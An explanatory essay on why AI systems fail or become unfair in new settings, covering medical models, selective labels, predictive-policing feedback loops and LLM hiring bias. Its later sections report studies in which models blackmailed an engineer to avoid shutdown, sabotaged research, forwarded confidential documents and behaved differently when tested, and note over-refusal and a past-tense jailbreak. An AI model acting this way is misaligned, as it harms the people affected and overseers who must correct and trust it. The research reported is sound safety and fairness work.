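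Published studies could overstate or understate how often systems fail in new settings. A widely used product that performs badly makes a more striking paper than one that works as advertised, and researchers may test a product because they already suspect it. But Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, so many failures would never be discovered. Some of the studies above are less likely to have been selected for bad results. Chekroud and colleagues registered their design in 2016, long before they published, and Wong and colleagues reported an improvement.

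Systematic reviews give a better picture because they gather every study that meets stated criteria. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, combined 34 studies and found an average AUC of 0.913, with a narrow uncertainty range of 0.887 to 0.933. But a hospital considering a model needs to know how it may perform in a single new setting. The range for that was much wider, from 0.660, close to what the first Epic model achieved at Michigan, to 0.983, which is nearly perfect.

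Even this range may be too favourable, since most of the studies looked back at old records and many came from the models' own developers. The 34 studies were also not fully independent of one another. Nine used data from the same edition of one public database of intensive care records, so good results across those nine could partly reflect the same data being counted several times.

Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, reviewed 78 studies of models that recognise standard views of a fetus in ultrasound images. Only 27 had tested a model at a hospital that supplied no training data. Accuracy there was typically 6.4 percentage points lower, and in the middle half of the studies the drop was between about 3 and 12 points. If these studies are at all representative, models usually lose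 a moderate amount of accuracy at a new hospital, and severe losses or no loss are less common. But teams may have been more likely to run an outside test when they expected a good result, in which case the typical loss would be larger.

Reviews contain much less evidence about unfairness, because few researchers test for it. Only 11 of the 78 ultrasound studies compared groups of mothers, and 5 of those 11 found significant accuracy gaps of more than five points between groups defined by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. Those 11 teams may have had particular reasons to look, so the true share could be lower than 5 in 11. But because so few studies checked, the shortage of proven unfairness in these cases is weak evidence that the systems were fair, especially since Yang and colleagues found that gaps can widen when a chest X-ray model moves to another hospital.

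## How does restricted use keep a system ignorant of the people it leaves out?

Most of the studies that did not compare groups could have done so. But sometimes the data needed for a comparison do not exist, because the way an institution uses a system determines whose outcomes it records. These limited records then seem to justify continuing to use the system in the same narrow way. This can happen when an institution sees outcomes only for people it selects, searches only where it expects to find something, or loses the users its product serves badly.

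### A lender that never learns

A hypothetical lender approves anyone with at least a 70 per cent chance of repaying. It believes that members of one group repay 60 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 80 per cent. It rejects them all, so its records never contain a repayment or a default by any of them. Retraining its model every month, even for ten years, gives the lender no reason to change its estimate, because the new data all come from other people.

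A lender that overestimates how often a group repays will discover its mistake by lending to its members. If it expects 80 per cent to repay and only 60 per cent do, about 40 of the first 100 borrowers will default instead of 20, and it will stop lending to the group. An error that leads it to reject a group persists, because it never sees whether those people would have repaid. An ordinary test on held-back records does not reveal this error, because those records also contain only people the lender approved, and its predictions about them may be excellent.

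Data like these have selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. The same problem arises with bail, because a judge learns whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing that defendant. This makes it hard even to compare a model with the judges who might use it. If the model's output favours releasing someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have come back.

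*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, proposes a way round this called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and the most lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants while a stricter one releases 700 of 1,000. Researchers rank the lenient judge's 900 by the model's risk scores and remove the riskiest 200, as if the court had jailed them too. The outcomes of the remaining 700 are known because the lenient judge released them all. If 70 of them failed to return to court, compared with 100 of the strict judge's 700, the model would have done better at the same rate of release.

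Researchers cannot use contraction to assess a rule that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. They also have to assume that the model would have jailed the 100 people whom that judge jailed. If every judge distrusts the same group, even the most lenient judge's records will contain few of its members.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections for a skewed sample, such as giving rare cases more weight, often fail with selective labels, even if the records include everything the decision-makers knew. One reason is that when experts consistently reject a certain kind of applicant, the data contain no outcomes for them.

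### A correction that creates a gap

A developer who suspects past prejudice might adjust a model until it treats groups equally. Kallus and Zhou (2018) show in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that this can fail if the developer measures equality only among people the old policy selected.

Suppose two groups each include 100 applicants who would repay a loan, 60 with long credit histories and 40 with short ones. In the past, the lender approved all 100 in the first group but only the 60 with long histories in the second. A new model approves only people with long histories. It accepts 60 of the 100 in each group, so it treats the groups equally by this measure. In the lender's records of past borrowers, however, it accepts 60 out of 100 in the first group and 60 out of 60 in the second, so it appears to favour the second. A developer could equalise the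 two rates by accepting short histories in the first group, but the model would then accept all 100 applicants who would repay in the first group and still only 60 in the second.

Kallus and Zhou prove that when the old policy gave one group more benefit of the doubt, a correction of this kind can leave the other group at a disadvantage again. Their example is New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict who was illegally carrying a weapon, and adjusted it so that, among people the police had stopped, it targeted 11 per cent of the innocent people in every ethnic group. They then used census data to estimate its effect across the whole city. It would still have targeted 11 per cent of innocent non-Hispanic white people, but 14 to 15 per cent of innocent Black people and 20 per cent of innocent white Hispanic people.

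The census supplies some information about people the police never stopped, but Kallus and Zhou still had to assume that, within each precinct and ethnic group, stopped and unstopped people were alike in every other respect the model used. This assumption is doubtful, because officers choose whom to stop partly by how people behave.

### When past prejudice reverses

Unrecorded behaviour can also bias a model in favour of the group that suffered from prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, consider a model that learns only from the results of searches. If officers search white pedestrians only when they behave very suspiciously, but search Black pedestrians on slight suspicion, a larger share of the Black pedestrians they search will be innocent. The model has no information about behaviour, so it gives Black pedestrians lower risk scores than it would if it had learned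 from searches by unprejudiced officers. Similarly, if a prejudiced manager hires only outstanding members of a group, the whole group will look outstanding in the resulting data.

Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and it is a serious objection to the slogan "bias in, bias out". But bias reversal does not help people whom the lender always rejects, since a model needs some members of a group to learn from. It also depends on what the model predicts. If developers train the model to imitate the officers' decisions, or count everyone the officers did not search as carrying nothing, the model inherits the prejudice. The result does not contradict Kallus and Zhou, because Rambachan and Roth studied models without a fairness correction.

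### Patrols and the records they produce

PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur, adapts a model of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports the objection that seismographs are everywhere and record an earthquake wherever it happens, whereas police officers discover many crimes only where they patrol.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent the process with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

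Suppose the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, but the officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime on any visit to either area. Over the next 100 days, the officer makes about 60 visits to A and finds 6 crimes, and makes about 40 visits to B and finds 4. The urn now holds 66 red balls and 44 black ones, still a 60/40 split. The new data show the same split as the old records even though the two areas are equally safe.

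In the long run, A's share of the balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls and whose average is A's starting share. With 60 and 40 balls, it will probably end up between 50 and 70 per cent. With 6 and 4, it could easily end up between 30 and 86 per cent, because chance discoveries in the first weeks have more influence. If the officer tossed a coin to choose the area instead, the new discoveries would approach an even split.

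A real difference between the areas makes the imbalance grow. Suppose the chance of finding a crime is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B. If B receives a share s of the visits, its share of new discoveries is

0.11s ÷ (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s))

B's share of new discoveries is greater than s, its share of visits, as long as the officer still visits both areas. When s is 50 per cent, B supplies 52.4 per cent of the new discoveries, which matches its share of crime. If B then receives 52.4 per cent of the visits, it supplies 54.8 per cent of the discoveries, and its share keeps rising as the process repeats. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually receives all the visits.

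With such a small difference, this can take a very long time. If the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour and keeps them all, it would typically take more than a trillion discoveries for B to have 90 per cent of the balls. The process is faster when the difference is larger or the records do not last. In a simulation based on Oakland, California, the true crime rates justified sending the officer to the busier of two areas 57 per cent of the time. But each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every day, and the share of visits to that area approached 100 per cent over 1,000 days.

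Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they arrive no matter where the officer is sent. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, if reports and discoveries have equal weight, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives B 53.6 per cent of visits in the long run, close to the correct 52.4. The loop is therefore most dangerous for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug use.

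This calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crimes equally often. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation based on Bogotá in which victims in some districts reported fewer of the crimes they suffered. The models predicted fewer hotspots in those districts, whatever the true crime rate.

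Ensign and colleagues correct the urn model by accounting for how likely the officer was to be present. Suppose the officer makes 900 visits to A and 100 to B, and finds 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. Dividing the crime counts by the chances of a visit, 0.9 and 0.1, gives 100 and 110, which is the correct ratio. Discarding discoveries at random has the same effect on average if the officer keeps 10 per cent of those from A and 90 per cent of those from B, leaving about 9 and 9.9. When the researchers filtered PredPol's data this way in the Oakland simulation, its predictions varied around the true rates. Without the filter, they fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the true rates.

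The weighted figures are unreliable for areas with few visits, because a single chance discovery may count a hundred times. The method cannot help with an area that nobody visits, and it assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both places. If they search harder in A, the weighted figures will still exaggerate A's crime.

### Users who leave

People can disappear from the data without anyone excluding them. If a speech recogniser often makes mistakes with a certain accent, some people with that accent will stop using it. The company then collects fewer recordings of the accent, and the next version may be worse for those who still use it.

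Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this as a series of rounds, with the developer retraining the system on its current users each time. For each group:

users in the next round = current users × share who stay + new users

Suppose that in each round 1,000 new people join each group, and the share of users who leave equals the group's error rate. A group with a 10 per cent error rate will settle at 10,000 users, and one with a 50 per cent error rate will settle at 2,000.

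Developers usually train a model to minimise its average error, which gives a larger group more influence. In one simulation, two groups started at equal size, and the model had similarly high accuracy for both. Random variation left one group slightly smaller, and retraining then made the model better for the larger group and worse for the smaller one. After 500 rounds, the data contained almost nobody from the smaller group.

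This loop requires a conflict between what works for one group and what works for the other. In the simulation, the best rule for one group was no better than guessing for the other. A model that could learn both accents without doing worse on either would be much less likely to drive one group away. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that an equal split between groups becomes unstable if improving the model for one group harms the other enough, given how readily dissatisfied users leave.

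The researchers also tested the idea on people. They trained autocomplete systems on tweets, with different proportions of African-American English and Standard American English, and collected feedback from 1,000 online workers who used them to copy out tweets in one of the two dialects. The workers rated the systems and said whether they would keep using them, and the researchers used these answers to simulate later rounds. A training method that gives extra weight to the largest errors raised retention among users typing African-American English from 70 to 85 per cent, and only slightly reduced it among the others.

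Developers can use the method without knowing which group anyone belongs to, but they have to guess how small the smallest group might be. Bad data can also produce large errors, so the method may prioritise noise or an attacker's inputs over a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. The experiment is weak evidence that people leave in this way, because the workers only stated their intentions.

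### Exploration

The lender can correct its mistake most directly by lending to some of the people it would normally reject. This is called exploration, because the lender accepts a risk in order to learn. Suppose it makes $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default, so it breaks even when 70 per cent of borrowers repay. It lends to 100 randomly chosen members of the rejected group. It loses $10,000 if 60 repay, as it believed they would, but if the true rate is 80 per cent, it makes about $10,000 on the trial and on every later hundred loans. A hundred loans are usually enough to tell rates of 60 and 80 per cent apart.

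Exploration can be targeted rather than random. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built two models to choose which applicants a large American company should interview for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so if two applicants had the same predicted chance, it picked the one whose prediction was less certain. When a model chose an applicant whom the company had in fact interviewed, the researchers updated that model with the result.

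| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model without exploration | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with exploration | 24.3% | 27% |

The model without exploration kept receiving new data but still interviewed fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters did. Adding exploration reversed this without a quota, though the hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the other model's. However, Li and colleagues ran the models on past applications, so they had to estimate hiring rates for people the company never interviewed from the results of similar people it did interview. The main measure of an applicant's quality was also the company's decision to hire, which may have been biased.

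The ethical case for exploration depends on what it does to people. An extra interview takes up an applicant's afternoon, but a loan to someone who cannot repay it may leave that person in debt. If a court released defendants at random to see who would reoffend, it would put strangers at risk without their consent. Searching more pedestrians to gather better data would burden innocent people, perhaps in neighbourhoods where police already search too many. Exploration is easier to justify when it offers excluded people a benefit than when it imposes a harm. But a lender that refuses to explore also harms the good borrowers it keeps turning away.

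Using existing differences between judges avoids these new risks, because the judges have already made their decisions. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) says that high stakes make careful evaluation both essential and more complicated. He describes new methods for selectively labelled data that other researchers have demonstrated in a real criminal justice setting. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) instead estimates the missing outcomes and allows for likely errors in those estimates. In partly artificial tests, its method was about as fair and effective as one with access to every true outcome. A real lender would have to make the loans before it could make that comparison.

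### Do these loops occur in practice?

Selective labels are common, since a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. It is less clear how often institutions stay wrong about a group as a result. The hiring study is some of the best evidence that this can happen, because it used real applications and found promising candidates whom both the recruiters and the ordinary model tended to overlook.

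The evidence for runaway policing comes mainly from simulations. *FairSense* (2025), a tool for studying long-term fairness, describes the policing loop as potential and tests it on artificial crimes. Semsar and colleagues used real crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of patrols from January 2019. Their eight scenarios varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. They compared PredPol with two versions of ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever recorded crime is densest.

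Feedback loops appeared with both approaches. PredPol was the most accurate method in seven of the eight scenarios, and in five it had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods. But its bias grew faster than hot-spot policing's, so it might have become the less fair method in a longer simulation. In some scenarios the patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what an earlier study of Oakland had found. The simulation had to treat the city's records as the true pattern of crime, although they omit any crime the police never heard about.

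A randomised trial in Los Angeles, which Semsar and colleagues also discuss, compared days when an algorithm chose where to patrol with days when human analysts did. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. This is good evidence that the algorithm was not much more biased than the analysts during the trial, but the analysts may have been biased too, and the trial did not examine the effects of retraining over a long period. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that a feedback loop may become visible only after a system has been in use for some time. Even then, an institution's own records may not reveal it, since a lender that wrongly rejects a whole group can still have a low default rate.

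## Do large general-purpose models escape the problem?

A sepsis model predicts only sepsis. General-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini can mark an essay, translate a letter or screen job applicants, and many companies now build products on them instead of training their own. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, a stage called pretraining. They then train it on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as refusing dangerous requests. A company that uses the finished model usually adjusts it only by writing instructions, called a prompt.

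One can argue that large general-purpose models escape the problem because their training data are broad, and systems fail in new settings when those data are narrow. A model trained on CVs from many countries, employment law and thousands of companies' careers pages will rarely encounter a situation unlike anything in its training. "Accuracy on the Line" gives this some support. In its experiments with wildlife photographs, scores in places seen in training predicted scores in new places much better for models pretrained on other images.

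Even broad data leave gaps, however. Suppose a hiring prompt can vary in ten ways, such as the employer, the job and the country, with five possibilities for each. That makes nearly ten million combinations, and a model's training data may include every possibility but not most of the combinations. The broad data are also used mainly in pretraining, whereas developers teach fairness and restraint largely in the second stage, with far fewer examples. Outsiders cannot easily check what a model was trained on, because companies usually limit what they disclose about training data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*.

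### Adding an employer to the test

Some of the clearest evidence on fairness comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, decide which candidates to interview. They gave each model the same CV under names that suggested a Black or a white candidate, or a man or a woman, so a consistent difference in interview rates had to come from the name. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to detailed principles for fair hiring.

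In simple tests adapted from earlier studies, these anti-bias instructions worked. Four open models, which anyone can download and inspect, selected Black and white candidates for interview at rates within about two percentage points of each other. Karvonen and Marks then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from the public careers page of a company such as Meta or General Motors. With these realistic details and the same instructions, the models showed gaps of up to 12 points, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. In Mistral Small, one of the open models, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

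Small changes to the prompt could remove a gap or bring it back. The three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no and the prompt described Meta. When they had to reason in writing first, the gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. (Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this last test, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everybody.)

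The cause is unclear. The praise for diversity on Meta's careers page might have explained the gaps, but they stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted every such phrase. The threshold for an interview may be part of the cause. Suppose a favoured name adds half a point to a candidate's score out of ten. If every CV scores at least 6 and the model recommends interviewing anyone above 5, the name changes nothing. If the threshold rises to 7, a CV worth 6.7 passes only with the favoured name. An easy test could therefore hide a preference that the model already had. This would fit the instruction about the top 10 per cent, but it is less obvious why a paragraph about company culture would raise the threshold.

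An employer would have seen no sign of bias in the models' written explanations, which gave a legitimate-sounding reason for each rejection. Where the gaps were statistically significant, Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They also found none in the explanations for 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed.

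Newer models may be harder to check by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### A correction that carried over

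Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal calculations. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates in layer after layer. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that is associated with race. If v is the activation for some new piece of text, its position along that direction is ⟨v, u⟩. The edit moves it to the midpoint b between the two groups:

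v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

If the groups' average positions are 4 and 2, then b is 3. Activations at 4.5 and 1.8 would both move to 3, and only their position along that direction changes. The researchers did this for race and gender, in every layer and for every piece of text.

The researchers had found the directions using artificial scenarios, but the edit also worked on real CVs in the realistic prompts. Gaps usually shrank to less than one point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit even worked when the CVs contained no names but mentioned an alumni group, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse CVs, and an edit derived from explicit signals of race removed most of the difference. Editing the models also lowered their scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points,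 depending on the model.

This is good evidence that a correction can transfer, probably because the models represent race in a similar way across many kinds of text. But the edit requires access to the model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on open models. Employers who rent a commercial model cannot apply it. The tests also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and the real CVs all came from information technology.

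### The opposite direction

All of these gaps favoured the same groups, but an employer who tried to allow for them in advance would be taking a risk, because bias in other models changed with the wording of the job advertisement. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six small open models, which rated how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "dominant" lowered the scores for women, and cooperative wording partly reversed this. Advertisements that asked for "seamless cultural fit" or a "polished professional style" lowered the scores of candidates who were not white.

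Several differences could explain the reversal. These models were much smaller than those Karvonen and Marks used, and they matched jobs to people instead of screening applicants. The prompts also stated each candidate's race or gender outright, and a further experiment showed that this label was the main cause. Whatever the reason, nobody could have predicted the direction of the bias from the earlier results.

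A single figure for race can also hide opposite effects for men and women. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an audit using more than 360,000 randomised CVs, in which leading models scored Black men lower and Black women higher. If the two effects were equal, an average over both sexes would show no effect of race.

### From one job to another

A general-purpose model may screen CVs in one company and answer medical questions in another, so it matters whether fairness at one job predicts fairness at the next. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on twelve datasets from nine fields. In many of the tests, they changed details such as a person's gender or ethnicity and measured how much the model's performance changed. They converted the results to scores from 0 to 1, where higher is fairer. The table gives the scores for four of the twelve datasets.

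| Model | Medical questions | Recruitment | Court cases | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Llama 1B | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

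Mekky and colleagues conclude that low bias in one field does not reliably predict low bias in another. The datasets use different measures, so a model's 0.81 in medicine is not strictly comparable with its 0.28 in law, but the models' rankings can be compared. Their ranking on court cases is nearly the reverse of their ranking on medical questions, with a rank correlation of about −0.86. But the correlation between medical questions and recruitment is about 0.90, so relative fairness did carry over between those two fields. Both correlations are uncertain because they rest on eight models, three of them from one family.

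The reversal on court cases may be less interesting than it looks. A model that is wrong about nearly everyone can look very fair, and the three Llama models did so poorly at the task that their accuracy had little room to differ between groups.

Refusals also caused some of the low scores. In one mental health test, Llama 3B refused more than 6,200 prompts, and words such as "minor" and "teenager" appeared to trigger the refusals. Mekky and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent safety filtering rather than demographic bias, but point out that it still discriminates, because some groups get fewer answers than others.

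Two popular remedies, more reasoning and greater size, had mixed effects. In high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 64 out of 100, while the other commercial models averaged 54. In education, recommendation and translation, it scored 48 and they scored 61. The largest of the three Llama models was the fairest of them in low-stakes tasks but the least fair in medium-stakes tasks. All three are very small by current standards, so their results are weak evidence about the largest models.

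### A bias that reappeared in Japan

Several studies of English-language CVs had found that models prefer women to equally qualified men. Japan is a demanding test of that finding, because women hold only about 11 per cent of management posts there. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, from GPT-4o to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 American CVs rewritten in Japanese and in Japan's standard format. The study showed the models each CV under 12 male and 12 female names.

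On a ten-point scale, candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models, but not in Llama 3.3 70B. They also scored 0.14 points higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture, which is hard to explain if the models were simply reproducing local custom.

The researchers then told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender. The average difference fell only to 0.14 points, which was not a statistically significant reduction. So the bias reappeared in Japan, but the kind of instruction that had worked in the simple American tests did not have its usual effect. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, and another might work better.

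Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the difference because it made the male and female versions identical. But real applications contain other clues to gender, as the alumni groups showed. Using software to replace each name with a placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42 per cent of the requests.

The careers in these CVs were still American, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both rewrote the CVs and took part in judging them. Neither should affect the comparison between men and women much, since each pair shared the same CV. But the study provides clearer evidence that the preference carries over to Japanese text and format than that it carries over to real Japanese candidates. The 0.16-point advantage is also small and would matter mainly to candidates close to the cut-off.

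### Languages with little written text

Japanese has an enormous written record, so this result is weak evidence about languages that have little written text. Suppose a model's pretraining data contain ten trillion words, and one word in 100,000 is in a certain minority language. That is 100 million words, but they may include very few examples of patients describing chest pain or tenants disputing an eviction. The later training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests or treat people equally uses far fewer examples, and may include none in that language. A language can therefore be within the support of the pretraining data but outside that of the later training data.

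A model may still apply what it learned in English to a language with little training text. That would considerably strengthen the argument that broad training helps a model generalise, but fluency, medical accuracy and fairness may not all carry over equally well. Checking only fluency would miss failures in the other two.

Karvonen and Marks cite research in which models inferred people's demographic traits from their writing style. The dialect of a cover letter could therefore affect a decision much as a name does, even if the name were deleted.

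Problems in these places may also take longer to come to light, because developers receive few complaints where their models have few users. This resembles the loop in which people with an unfamiliar accent stop using a speech recogniser. Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They call for more research into how risks vary between regions, including these three.

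### Training against the test

Developers also use the second stage to try to teach behaviours other than fairness. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models largely to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user, but in the scenario the model read emails and used software tools on its own.

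The researchers compared several kinds of further training for Claude Sonnet 4. After each, they measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which the AI does not misbehave | 30 million tokens | 15% |
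| Similar cases, in which the AI also discusses its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of these | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data resembled the tests much less than the other training data did, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only talked about it. Training on it still matched the best test result with about a twenty-eighth of the text. It also led to the best overall behaviour in a separate audit of other kinds of misconduct, which training on cases like the tests did not reduce. Training on cases like the tests can therefore leave a developer worse off than not doing it, because it hides the symptom that would have revealed the wider problem.

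Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on cases like the tests, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice worked because it taught reasons as well as right answers. An example in which an AI declines to blackmail an engineer fits both the rule "never blackmail engineers in stories like this" and the rule "do not use people's secrets to get your way". Goodman described this ambiguity, and a stated reason helps to settle which rule the example illustrates. The quality of the reasons mattered too. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step,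 the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

Other unlikely materials also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations made improvement faster, even though the model did not need to use the tools. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they do not fully understand why some of these methods work, and that their tests cover a limited set of situations.

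Later evidence is mixed. Seven months after that study, Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment rather than the result of a single experiment, but it comes from a colleague at the company that had reported the successes.

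On the other hand, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Public tests already measure these faults, and the agents had to improve scores on several tests at once, which makes it harder to succeed by fitting the peculiarities of one. The result is encouraging for known faults but less informative about faults that nobody can yet measure.

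### Narrow training with wide effects

The effects of training can also spread well beyond the intended task. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models, including GPT-4o, to write computer code with hidden security flaws. Some of these models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports a version of the same test on models trained to have a particular character. None of them showed the most blatant misconduct. But after a second round of training, based on a constitution, 15 to 40.5 per cent of their answers showed subtler problems, compared with 1 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Some of the flagged answers were only politically sensitive, so these figures may overstate the harm. In another test, two of the character-trained models forwarded confidential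 documents to an outsider, which gpt-oss-20b declined to do. Yet all the character-trained models refused a harmful request that gpt-oss-20b answered. The training seems to have improved some behaviour and worsened other behaviour.

An apparently harmless change, such as training a model to sound warm and empathetic, can have a similar effect. In a study described by Bengio and colleagues, models trained this way became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

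Training can have wide effects even without explanations. The insecure code consisted of bare examples, yet it affected behaviour in general. One possible reason is that the effects of training spread when it changes the kind of character a model portrays. On this view, a programmer who hides flaws in a customer's code is malicious, so a model trained to write like one may become malicious elsewhere. An AI with almost any character could decline to blackmail someone in a story, so training on such examples may have only narrow effects.

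This account is plausible, and Kutasov and colleagues had some success using similar ideas to choose their training data. Before they tested documents about Claude's character, they expected them to have wide effects. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) examines this question in models trained on different moral outlooks, including versions of Kant's and Aristotle's ethics and one that values obedience. The wider effects of training are somewhat predictable, but nobody can yet reliably predict, before testing, how far a given set of examples will change a model or whether all the changes will be welcome.

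### Tests before release

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in use. Many tests do not measure what they are supposed to. For example, a model can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut. Tests also cannot cover every way of using a general-purpose model. Researchers have bypassed safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

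Good test scores do not rule out harm in use, either. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong test results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. A few bad answers are almost inevitable in that many interactions, so a hospital would mainly want to know how often they occur and how that compares with the rate for doctors.

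Unlike an X-ray classifier, a general-purpose model may distinguish a test from real use, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. A developer could then test a model on a perfect random sample of real tasks and still get a misleading result, if some feature of the test revealed that it was a test. The similarity premise would have to cover such features as well as the tasks.

Most of this evidence concerns abilities and dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the 2026 report and left out bias, which the 2025 edition had covered. The evidence that the gap extends to fairness therefore comes mainly from studies like those of hiring, and most of the models they tested are now one or more generations old. Newer models may be fairer, but results for older models cannot establish that they are.

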